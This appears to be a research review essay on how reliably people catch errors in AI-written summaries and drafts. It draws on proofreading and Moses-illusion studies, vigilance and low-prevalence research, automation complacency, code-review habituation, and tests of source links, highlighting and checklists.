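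People may find errors they didn't make more easily in their own writing than in other people's. When a computer program put wrong function words (small grammatical words such as "of" and "the") into passages, people found them more easily in passages they had written themselves. This advantage seemed to shrink when changes to the typescript made their own writing look less familiar. People checking an AI summary of their own work didn't make its errors either, but the summary usually changes their wording, so they may lose this advantage.

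Most of this research concerns typing errors, which differ from the errors that matter most in a summary. A reader can miss the mistake in "student like" because they understand what the writer meant. "Walking reduces falls" has no typing error, and to see that the claim is too strong, the reader has to compare it with what the study found. Knowing the study is more likely to help with that.

The two kinds of error overlap in small words that can change a scientific claim, such as "not" and "may". Burgoyne cites an eye-tracking study in which readers looked directly at 83% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 38% of function words, the group that includes "not" and "may". Readers can take in a short word without looking directly at it, so they don't necessarily miss the other 62%.

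### The Moses illusion

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually say "two", even if they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Checking a summary of your own work is more like this than like proofreading, because the words are spelled correctly and you already have the knowledge needed to spot the error.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews research on how people miss errors about facts they know. In the original experiments (Erickson and Mattson, 1981), people were warned that some questions might be faulty. They still answered 52.3% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong, counting only questions where they knew the relevant fact. When they instead judged statements as true or false, with the wrong name at the beginning, they missed 26.5% of the errors. Someone checking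 a summary is also judging statements, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

A common explanation is that readers compare only part of a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. Moses fits well because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure. When the experimenters replaced him with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) likewise finds that the illusion depends on how closely the wrong word is related to the right one. A language model is more likely to write something close to the truth than something absurd, so its errors tend to be the kind that people checking a summary miss.

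Caring more about the answer helps only a little. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, 98 students answered 20 faulty questions, each with "can't say" among the options. They still gave the tempting answer about half the time, although some may not have known the correct facts. In later experiments, participants could win or lose money on their answers, which reduced these errors only slightly. An author's wish to protect their reputation may not help much more, unless it leads them to check in a different way.

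Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors while answering questions from both fields, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the error was bolded and underlined. They were unlikely to have skipped a word marked like that, so they probably read it but didn't compare it with what they knew.

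An article in The Conversation gives an example from biology: "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?" Some biology graduate students tried to answer the question, even though they must have known that water contains hydrogen, not helium. History students tried to answer it more often.

Missing an error can also affect what the checker later remembers. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that failing to notice false details harmed memory. Cantor and Marsh's specialists were less likely to repeat such errors later when the errors concerned their own field, so one bad summary is unlikely to make an author forget what their study found. A co-author who joined late might be more vulnerable.

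These results probably overstate the risk that authors will miss errors. A graduate student learned about the gold rush from books, whereas an author designed the study, ran it and answered reviewers' questions about it. An author checking a summary also doesn't have to answer a question at the same time, so they have less to distract them. But the experiments do show that an expert who knows a fact can fail to notice when a text contradicts it.

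### Familiar content in unfamiliar words

An AI summary of an author's paper presents familiar content in unfamiliar wording. The older experiments did not study this combination. Their participants proofread wording they already knew, wording entirely new to them, or isolated questions.

The wording of an AI summary can be very unfamiliar to the author of the original work. Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues had three language models summarise 25 unpublished short stories (*Reading Subtext*, 2024). Only about 5% of the three-word sequences in GPT-4's summaries also appeared in the story. A summary of a research paper would share more wording with the paper, because technical terms have few synonyms, but most of its sentences would still be new to the author. Authors can't fill in words from memory if they have never seen the sentence, so Daneman and Stainton's explanation for the writers' poor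 proofreading mostly doesn't apply. The Moses illusion still applies, because it depends on the meaning of a sentence rather than memory of its exact words.

Subbiah and colleagues also come closest to testing authors as checkers. Nine writers, eight of them with a writing degree, judged summaries of their own stories. They took about five to ten minutes per story, while the researchers took 60 to 90. The researchers had to read each story first, but that explains only a small part of the gap, since the stories averaged roughly 3,300 words, or about 14 minutes of reading at the speed used in the Melbourne calculation. They may have spent the rest of the time searching the story for evidence, though they may also have been more thorough.

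The writers' speed may have made them less accurate. They first scored each summary for faithfulness from 1 to 4, where 4 meant that everything in it was correct. Seven of the nine then went through their summaries again and highlighted individual errors. They highlighted an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors per summary in those they had just called entirely correct, about the same as in those they had given a 3 (0.87).

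Some of those errors may have been too small to affect a fair overall score. Even so, an author who reads a summary once and decides it seems right has not checked it very thoroughly. The writers' second pass can't give a catch rate either, because nobody knew how many errors the summaries contained. The writers also couldn't mark most omissions, because they could only highlight text that was there.

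Nelson thinks authors see a summary of their own work as, at best, "as good as" what they would write. But one of the nine writers praised a summary for including analysis the writer hadn't thought of. Summaries that got top marks for analysis still contained an average of 1.22 interpretations that the writers later marked as unsupported, so an author who is impressed by a summary may check it as poorly as an impressed stranger would.

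One researcher's experience suggests that authors save time when checking AI summaries of their own work. *Will ChatGPT get your research into New York Times?*, published by Springer Nature Communities, describes using ChatGPT to turn published papers into opinion pieces. ChatGPT began adding convincing "facts" that were never part of the research. The researcher could easily correct statements about their own work, but checking summaries of other people's work took at least as long as writing from scratch.

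This is an anecdote from one person, who gives no times and had no way of knowing which errors they had missed. It does fit the large difference in time between Subbiah's writers and the researchers. It also suggests that an author should check the opening sentence of an abstract more slowly. Abstracts are mostly about the author's own results, but the opening sentence often describes earlier research, which the author knows less well.

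### One sentence with two errors

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Among adults aged 65 to 80, regular walking was associated with fewer falls," and the AI summary changes it to "Regular walking reduces falls in adults." The summary presents a correlation as a cause and omits the age range.

The author could catch the first change from memory. She knows her team only observed people and did not assign anyone to walk, so the study can't show that walking prevented the falls. This fact shaped the whole project, and a reviewer may well have raised it. But she could still miss the change, because "reduces" is close enough to "was associated with fewer" to seem right. She may also believe that walking prevents falls, so the stronger sentence would match her opinion even though it goes beyond her evidence.

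The second change is harder to catch because no word in the sentence is wrong. After two years of studying people in their late sixties and seventies, the author may picture them when she reads "adults" and not notice that the age limit is missing. A stranger might be more likely to ask which adults the sentence means. Even if the author notices the gap, she may not remember whether the range began at 60 or 65. To catch this kind of omission reliably, she needs to compare the sentence with the paper's description of the sample.

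Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm the error would do. Suppose that one summary in ten drops a limit like this, that the author catches half of these omissions from memory, and that spending four more minutes with the paper open would catch the rest. Checking 20 summaries this way would then take 80 extra minutes and prevent one error. That is worthwhile if the error would do more harm than the loss of 80 minutes. An error in a published abstract might well do so, because a doctor could apply the finding to patients of 40.

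### Testing authors against equally expert readers

None of these studies compares how many errors authors and equally expert non-authors catch in the same summaries. Gravel's researchers and the *Science* writers knew the work they were judging, but neither study had a matching group of outsiders or a known number of errors.

Researchers could fill this gap by working in pairs, each made up of two people in the same narrow field who had not worked together. Both would check an AI summary of their own paper and one of their partner's. Every summary would then have one checker who wrote the paper and one who didn't, and every checker would work in both roles, so differences in how careful people are or how hard the summaries are to check would not distort the comparison.

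The experimenters would have to plant the errors, because even careful readers disagree about which errors a summary contains. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three experts judge whether 96 AI summaries were faithful to very short stories. Before discussing their disagreements, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. Even when checkers agree, they may not have found every error. A separate group of paid readers agreed with one another almost perfectly but missed errors that were obvious once someone pointed them out. For example, they accepted a summary that described a narrator as dreaming of finding love, when in the story he says of a woman that "her heart was mine" and then cuts it out.

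A co-author of each paper could prepare the summary by correcting the AI's draft and then planting six errors: two wrong numbers, two overstated claims and two missing limitations. The main author would not see the draft beforehand. Some summaries should contain no planted errors, to show how often people object to correct sentences.

The non-authors would read the paper first, and the experimenters would time that reading separately from the checking. Everyone would then list the summary's errors without looking at the paper. Next, they would check the summary again and add to their lists. A randomly chosen third should do this second check without the paper and the rest with it, since people might find more errors just by looking twice.

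With 20 pairs, and planted errors in three quarters of the summaries, the experiment would give participants 180 chances to catch an error in a summary of their own work and 180 in a summary of their partner's. That is enough to detect a large difference in the overall catch rate, but probably not a small one, or one confined to missing limits. Missing limits would need a larger trial because an author's knowledge could either help or hurt in catching them. An author might remember the age range and notice that it is missing, or might fill it in from memory without noticing. A partner who had read the paper an hour earlier might be more likely to notice the omission and less likely to fill it in.

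## Does checking get worse with time and as errors become rare?

A researcher may check two AI-written abstracts a year, but a doctor with an AI scribe checks drafts all day, and most of them contain no serious error. Three effects could lower that doctor's catch rate. In the vigilance decrement, people detect fewer rare signals the longer they monitor for them. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss targets more often when targets are rare, even early in a session. In automation complacency, people monitor a system less carefully because it is usually right and they trust it. The three often occur together, since a reliable AI makes few errors and people come to trust it. But they call for different responses, because a break may refresh a tired checker but leaves errors just as rare.

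### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens missed German submarines they should have seen. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why in 1943. He built a large clock with a single pointer that jumped forward about once a second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. Observers typically did this for two hours. Mackworth reported in 1948 that their detection had dropped by roughly 10% to 15% after 30 minutes.

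About one jump in 150 was a double jump throughout the session, so the decline came from time on the task and not from a change in how rare they were.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research since Mackworth's work. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so trying harder may not help people who check AI drafts.

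The decline has two main explanations. One is that watching closely is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention, as *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) summarises. The other is underload: so little happens that the observer's mind wanders. Breaks would help in either case, but the telephone call fits underload better, because talking to someone takes attention and isn't much of a rest. Klein and Feltmate also describe an early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But several studies found that people became worse at recognising targets mainly when events came quickly, which exhaustion explains better than underload. Both explanations may be right, for different kinds of work.

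### Missing more errors without seeing less

A checker whose catch rate falls may have become worse at recognising errors, or only more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that every sentence in a draft gives the checker some degree of suspicion. Correct sentences average 0 on this scale and wrong ones average d′ ("d-prime"), and both kinds vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance d′ is the checker's sensitivity. The checker flags every sentence whose suspicion exceeds some threshold, called the response criterion. Then

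d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of correct sentences that the checker flags, and z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The criterion is at −z(false-alarm rate).

In the invented example below, a fresh checker catches 84% of errors. The other three rows show different ways that rate could fall to 50%.

| Checker | Errors caught | Correct sentences flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
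|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| More reluctant to flag | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Less able to recognise errors | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Skips two fifths of the sentences | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The reluctant checker can tell errors from correct statements as well as before but wants more evidence before objecting. An experimenter can't distinguish this checker from the one who has lost sensitivity by catch rate alone, and also has to count false alarms. A checker who skips sentences appears to have both problems, even though they judge the sentences they read as well as before.

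Real checkers can be reluctant in this way. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a set of AI judges that rate teaching videos. Experts reviewing the ratings caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If the bell curves are a fair description, the same experts could have caught about 68% of the errors by objecting to a quarter of the correct ratings. Whether that would be better depends on how long it takes to deal with a false alarm.

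Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about which kind of change causes the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe two conflicting studies from 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that observers lost sensitivity. By 1979 Raja Parasuraman had concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in most of them. Klein and Feltmate note that this finding has been challenged again, partly because observers in many of the studies raised so few false alarms that sensitivity is hard to estimate. Some observers may also have stopped watching for a while, like the checker in the last row of the table.

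### Rare errors

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool, a task meant to resemble airport baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

Many experiments have since found the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing rare targets with targets that appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to say that one was there, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.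 The effect was not measurably smaller for professional radiologists and baggage screeners than for novices.

People seem most likely to miss targets that are extremely rare. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. People playing a game have little reason to be thorough, but the gap is very large.

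Some of these misses come from haste. People who rarely find a target start answering faster, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that they corrected many of their misses when they could go back and change an answer. A clinician who has signed fifty good notes in a row might also benefit from being able to go back and correct a mistake.

Other misses may be due to boredom, which would make the effects of rarity and time on task harder to separate. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering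 accounted for most of the effect of rarity. Leaving mind wandering out of the statistical models made them much worse at predicting misses, while leaving out rarity made little difference. The experimenters didn't control when people's minds wandered, though, so difficulty with the search may have caused some of the mind wandering.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every search whether they were right. When the feedback is nearly always "correct, nothing there", people learn to expect nothing. Someone checking AI drafts almost never gets such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. The effect won't necessarily disappear, though, because Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found that people missed more of the rare targets.

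Without feedback, rarity can also have the opposite effect. People sorting items one at a time sometimes start putting more borderline cases into a category as it becomes rare. Similarly, an author who finds no false claims in AI abstracts might start treating clumsy phrases as errors, and would then spend more time on repairs without making the abstracts more accurate.

Adding a second checker may not solve the problem, because rarity biases everyone in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined several people's judgements of each image. This reduced the miss rate in most cases, but not when targets made up 10% of the images. In one of those experiments, each person missed more than half of the targets, so the majority was usually wrong about them.

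### Trusting a system that usually works

Rarity makes people worse at finding a tool in a suitcase even when no machine is involved, but automation complacency depends on what someone believes about the machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts are prone to it as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. A doctor who checks a draft reply between patients has these competing demands, but an author who sets aside twenty minutes to check an abstract doesn't have to.

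Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch for failures, but an operator will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also tick an approval box beneath an AI draft without noticing what the draft says.

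Mackworth's observers still caught most of the double jumps after half an hour, so Bainbridge goes too far in calling it humanly impossible to watch for unlikely abnormalities for more than about that long. Bainbridge argues more convincingly that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer uses more information than the operator can, or works faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. An author checking a summary of their own paper is much better placed, because they know what they found and can open the paper.

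Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help. They made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer was extra work. An author who mentally composes an abstract before reading the AI's version would similarly save little effort.

The effort of correcting an error also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions that they were told came from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Similarly, the experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases where the AI was right, although they had recognised far more errors than that.

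Wrong advice may also make errors harder to recognise. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. When the AI's prediction was wrong, their performance fell steeply, and so did their ability to tell matching faces from different ones. Rarity, by contrast, usually makes people more reluctant to report a target but no worse at distinguishing it. However, participants faced no consequences for accepting a wrong answer, so they had little reason to examine the photographs closely.

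### From laboratory tasks to drafts

An error in a draft stays on the page, whereas Mackworth's observers had only a moment to see the pointer's double jump. Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent, reviewing the field in the 1970s, expected no decline in detection for signals that stay visible. Reading is also more varied than watching a pointer, and the reader sets the pace. A two-hundred-word abstract takes about a minute to read, and even a slow check would probably be finished before Mackworth's observers began to flag.

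The low-prevalence effect can't be dismissed in the same way. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that radiologists examine images that stay in view until they choose to move on. Experiments on rare targets often work like this too. In the one by Dewis and colleagues, each display remained until the person answered, and people still missed more of the rare targets. People who set their own pace can look longer, but they tend to look for less time.

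Song's study of emergency physicians in Seoul suggests that how well people catch rare errors depends heavily on the job. Each physician checked 50 drafts at a median of 32 seconds each, which took about 27 minutes in total, roughly the point where vigilance becomes a problem. The drafts contained one fabrication, and five of the six physicians caught it. If each draft made ten to fifteen statements, one statement in 500 to 750 was false, which is about as rare as the luggage items that players missed 73% of the time. One error proves little, but it is a reason not to apply the luggage figures directly to drafts.

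Time on task should hardly matter for most authors, because they check few drafts. Rarity and trust could matter more, since someone who uses AI for other writing may already expect its drafts to be right. A clinician with a full inbox could plausibly face all three effects. These are inferences from experiments that used clocks, suitcases and letters of the alphabet. The best test would be to give people a long series of AI summaries with planted errors, vary how common the errors are, and track the catch rate throughout. Each of the past year's experiments does only part of this.

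### What happens over a series of AI outputs?

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, came closest. They recruited 48 people, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The investigators said that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The others saw the AI's answer first.

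With the AI's advice, participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a correct answer meant rejecting the AI's advice. The catch rate was therefore 58%, and participants accepted the other 42% of the wrong advice.

Fatigue doesn't explain the fall, because participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were initially about as accurate in the last block as in the first. Their accuracy dropped when the advice changed their minds. After seeing it, they got 52% right in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, so forming an opinion first didn't protect them. They had also become less confident in their own answers, even though those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people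 to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the investigators asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so. This suggests that human checkers can't be relied on to notice when an AI starts to fail.

The experiment doesn't show how the catch rate changed from block to block, because the published accuracy figures for the earlier blocks combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. The AI also always became worse, so the order of the blocks could have affected the results. The last block included an extra warning sign, a mismatch between the sound and the picture of each heartbeat, which may have confused people instead of alerting them.

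The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, also used a sequence, with every radiologist seeing the ten correct suggestions first. We therefore can't tell how much that good start contributed to the errors they later accepted. Comparing them with a group who saw wrong suggestions from the beginning would have shown this.

Lijo tested the effect of belief directly, but with a Claude model as the reviewer. The model checked AI-written briefs of company figures and could look up one line of the filings at a time. When the true error rate was 30%, the model made 7.2 fewer look-ups if Lijo told it the rate was 3%. When Lijo gave the true rate, the model checked more as errors became more common. A false belief about reliability can evidently reduce checking even without boredom, though people may respond differently.

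Evidence on whether people get worse at checking as they tire is mixed. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged a series of short texts, and their detection of fake news fell from 71.2% in the first ten responses to 60.9% in responses 21 to 30. The analysis was exploratory and did not adjust for people who dropped out, so those who reached the later texts may have differed from those who didn't. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no decline among people who picked which of two texts seemed human. Their results were nearly identical in the early, middle and late thirds of a session, but they did little better than guessing from the start, so they had almost no room to get worse. Neither task involved comparing a draft with its source.

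### Do code reviewers become careless?

Some longer records of people checking AI's work come from software development. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over about seven months as they reviewed changes to shared software proposed by AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, they commented on particular lines of code 22% less often and wrote 28% fewer words in total.

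In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes had not become shorter either. Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers were probably approving out of habit. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more changes but inspected them as closely as before.

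That argument is weak. Someone with good reason to trust the code also has good reason to inspect it less. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers often comment on what they want changed, so better code would attract fewer comments from an equally careful reviewer. All four main agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of the code's quality over time and that higher approval would be rational if it improved. Without that measure, the study can't show whether reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors.

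The time figures don't settle it either, because they mostly measure how long changes waited, not how long anyone spent reading them. The median time between the agent proposing a change and a review arriving rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a related study of code review, also found a steady trend in approval over time, but not the predicted decline in the language of the reviews. If reviewers had stopped paying attention, one might expect their comments to become emptier.

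### When checking less is sensible

If an AI is right more often, it can make sense to spend less time checking it. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) deliberately adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and accepted low-stakes output more readily.

Even a falling catch rate can be sensible. Let p be the share of sentences that are wrong, A the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a residual error. In signal detection theory, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

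d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)A / (pL)] / d′

If a false alarm takes up two minutes in looking something up and a residual error takes up 18, the best criterion for the fresh checker in the table, whose d′ is 2, depends on how many sentences are wrong. When 10% are wrong, the best criterion is 1.0, and the checker catches 84% of errors. When only 2% are wrong, it rises to about 1.85, and the checker catches 56%. Residual errors still fall from 1.6 to 0.9 per hundred sentences because there were fewer errors to begin with. Keeping the criterion at 1.0 would leave only 0.3, but false alarms and residual errors together would then take up 37 minutes per hundred sentences instead of 22.

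If a residual error caused a larger loss, of 98 minutes, the best criterion for the improved drafts would be 1.0 again, and a checker who had become more reluctant to object would be making a mistake. Relaxing to a degree that is reasonable for an internal memo can therefore be wrong for a published abstract.

People don't always choose to check less, though. Some of those interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* had not noticed at the time that they were checking less. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. Someone who had deliberately accepted a small risk of invented citations might have been annoyed to find one, but not surprised at how little they had been checking.

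*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes warning signs that a company could measure. One is that reviews become shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This is ambiguous, because practice also makes people faster. Another is that reviewers spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work. This is better evidence of careless checking, because complicated work usually has more chances for error and a sensible reviewer would normally give it more time.

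Planted errors would be even more informative if experimenters varied how much harm the errors could do. A checker who is sensibly saving effort should still catch wrong doses and sample sizes but let clumsy phrases through more often. If the catch rate falls equally for both, the checker has probably stopped paying attention. Experimenters should also count false alarms, to distinguish checkers who are reluctant to object from those who fail to recognise errors.

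Experimenters could also raise the error rate partway through without announcing it, as Schlicker and colleagues did, but tell some checkers afterwards which outputs were wrong. Those checkers should soon start checking more if they are sensible, and any who didn't would be acting out of habit. Schlicker's participants are harder to judge, because nobody told them when the AI was wrong and they had reason to believe the 96%. Authors often have as little information, since an author who misses an error in an AI abstract will count that draft as another good one unless a reader complains.

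## Which aids make checking cheaper or more accurate?

Telling people to pay more attention does little good, but software or a different way of working might help more. An aid can lower the checking time, C, or raise the catch rate, d, in the break-even condition. It can also lower both, which is not worthwhile if the author saves ten minutes but leaves twice as many errors in the text. Few experiments have measured both time and catch rate, and some popular aids have not been tested for either.

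### Links from the draft to its source

Much of the work in checking a statement is finding the passage that should support it. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a tool that finds these passages for summaries of medical notes. GPT-4 writes the summary, splits it into claims and matches each claim with a passage in the note. When the reader points at a claim, the tool highlights the matching passage beside it.

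Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient council, used the tool to answer questions about other patients' notes. When the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, readers with links answered 70% of the questions correctly and took 1.8 minutes on average, while readers without links answered 12.5% correctly and took 2.9 minutes. When the summaries were accurate, readers scored 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

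The links improved both speed and accuracy, but the 70% doesn't measure how many errors an author would catch when checking a draft. Each question was about the point on which the summary and the note disagreed, which told readers where to look, and an author gets no such hint. The result does show how little people notice without links. Readers without links were wrong seven times out of eight, and about as confident as when they had links.

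The links can be wrong too. Doctors reviewed 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 wrong. Checking one 150-word summary and its links typically took these doctors 10 to 25 minutes, which is enough time for some people to write the summary themselves.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how long 162 members of the public took to check AI-written answers and how many errors they made. Each person judged 15 answers to questions, such as where a study took place, about three news articles on threatened animals. The investigators had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

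The published results give the share of answers that people judged correctly and the share they accepted. Correct answers that people accepted count equally towards both, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3d − 0.3(1 − d) = 0.6d − 0.3

Solving for d gives the catch rates in the table, and the false alarms follow from them.

| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
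|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The matching paragraphs cut checking time by 28% without lowering the catch rate, though people rejected more correct answers. The AI explanations cut the time by 45% but nearly halved the catch rate. Overall accuracy barely reflects that drop, because most answers were right and someone who accepts almost everything will judge those correctly. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, so the explanations seem mainly to have made people less willing to reject answers.

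This was a harsh test of AI explanations. The model that wrote them had also produced the answers and was instructed to justify them, but participants were told that a different AI was checking. A more neutral explanation might do less harm. The paragraphs also looked less useful for answers that summarised several parts of an article, as most sentences in an abstract do.

Links work well for fabrications because the checker starts from a statement and looks for support. If the software finds none, or finds a passage that contradicts the statement, the checker can see the problem. Omissions "leave nothing to be noticed in the summary itself" (*An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, 2024), so there is nothing to attach a link to. Irons and colleagues also cite earlier work in which excerpts made people faster but led them to miss more key information.

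A link can reveal that a draft left out a limit on a finding, but only if the linked passage states that limit. If a draft says that walking reduces falls "in adults" and the link leads to a sentence about adults aged 65 to 80, the author can see that the age range is missing. The author wouldn't see a limitation that appears only in the discussion section by following that link.

Links can also show what a summary leaves out. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool, holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary covers. That could work for a 300-word note, but nearly all of a research paper would stay unhighlighted, because a summary has to omit most of it. An author could still look at just the limitations and the sample description, and ask why any unhighlighted passage there is missing from the draft. Nobody seems to have tested this.

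### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can also mark the passages most likely to be wrong, so the checker knows where to focus. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE*. In the main experiment, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Some had no highlights. Others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, the translation model's own uncertainty, or which words other professionals had tended to change.

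No kind of highlight made editing consistently faster. Two thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them on medical text, some taking twice as long, although two thirds were faster with them on social media posts. Highlights based on human corrections did only modestly better than automatic ones, so a more accurate detector may not be enough to save time.

The investigators also planted 13 critical errors, including reversed numbers and statements turned into their opposites. The translators caught most of them with every kind of highlight. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they neglected the unmarked text. To find out, experimenters would have to plant errors in both marked and unmarked passages and compare the catch rates with those of people who had no highlights.

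Highlighting can help even if the author neglects the unmarked passages. Suppose that an author normally catches half of all errors, and that highlighting raises this to 90% for the errors it marks. If the software marks 60% of the errors, the author catches 54% of the total even without checking the unmarked passages. If it marks only 40%, the author catches 36% of the total from the marked passages, and has to catch about 23% of the unmarked errors to match the original 50%. The marked share is likely to be low for summaries, since software can't highlight information that the summary leaves out.

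People also misunderstand the marks. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence ratings. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so the user wouldn't need to. Someone who assumes the same about unmarked text won't check it.

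Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, but it measured trust and perceived accuracy, not errors caught or time spent checking. Confidence ratings and sources had small effects, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. They cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but reject more correct ones. As with the matching paragraphs, some of the apparent gain in vigilance was a greater readiness to reject any answer.

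### Checklists

A checklist can prompt the checker to look for what is missing from the draft. Veletsianos (2025), in *Simple Checklists to Verify the Accuracy of AI-Generated Research Summaries*, proposes that researchers who share AI summaries of their papers complete a checklist and publish it with the summary. The proposal is mainly about audio and video summaries, but the items suit written ones equally well. The academic version has ten items, including whether the conclusions stay within the study's scope and whether the major limitations are included. A six-item version for the public covers whether the summary describes who took part and whether it overstates the findings.

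This aid is one of the few designed for authors checking summaries of their own work. But Veletsianos reports no test of it, so its effect on checking time and the share of errors caught is unknown.

The items about limitations and participants seem the most useful, because they name things that are easy to forget. The item about whether the summary omits "anything of significance" is less helpful, since answering it requires the whole search that a checklist is supposed to guide.

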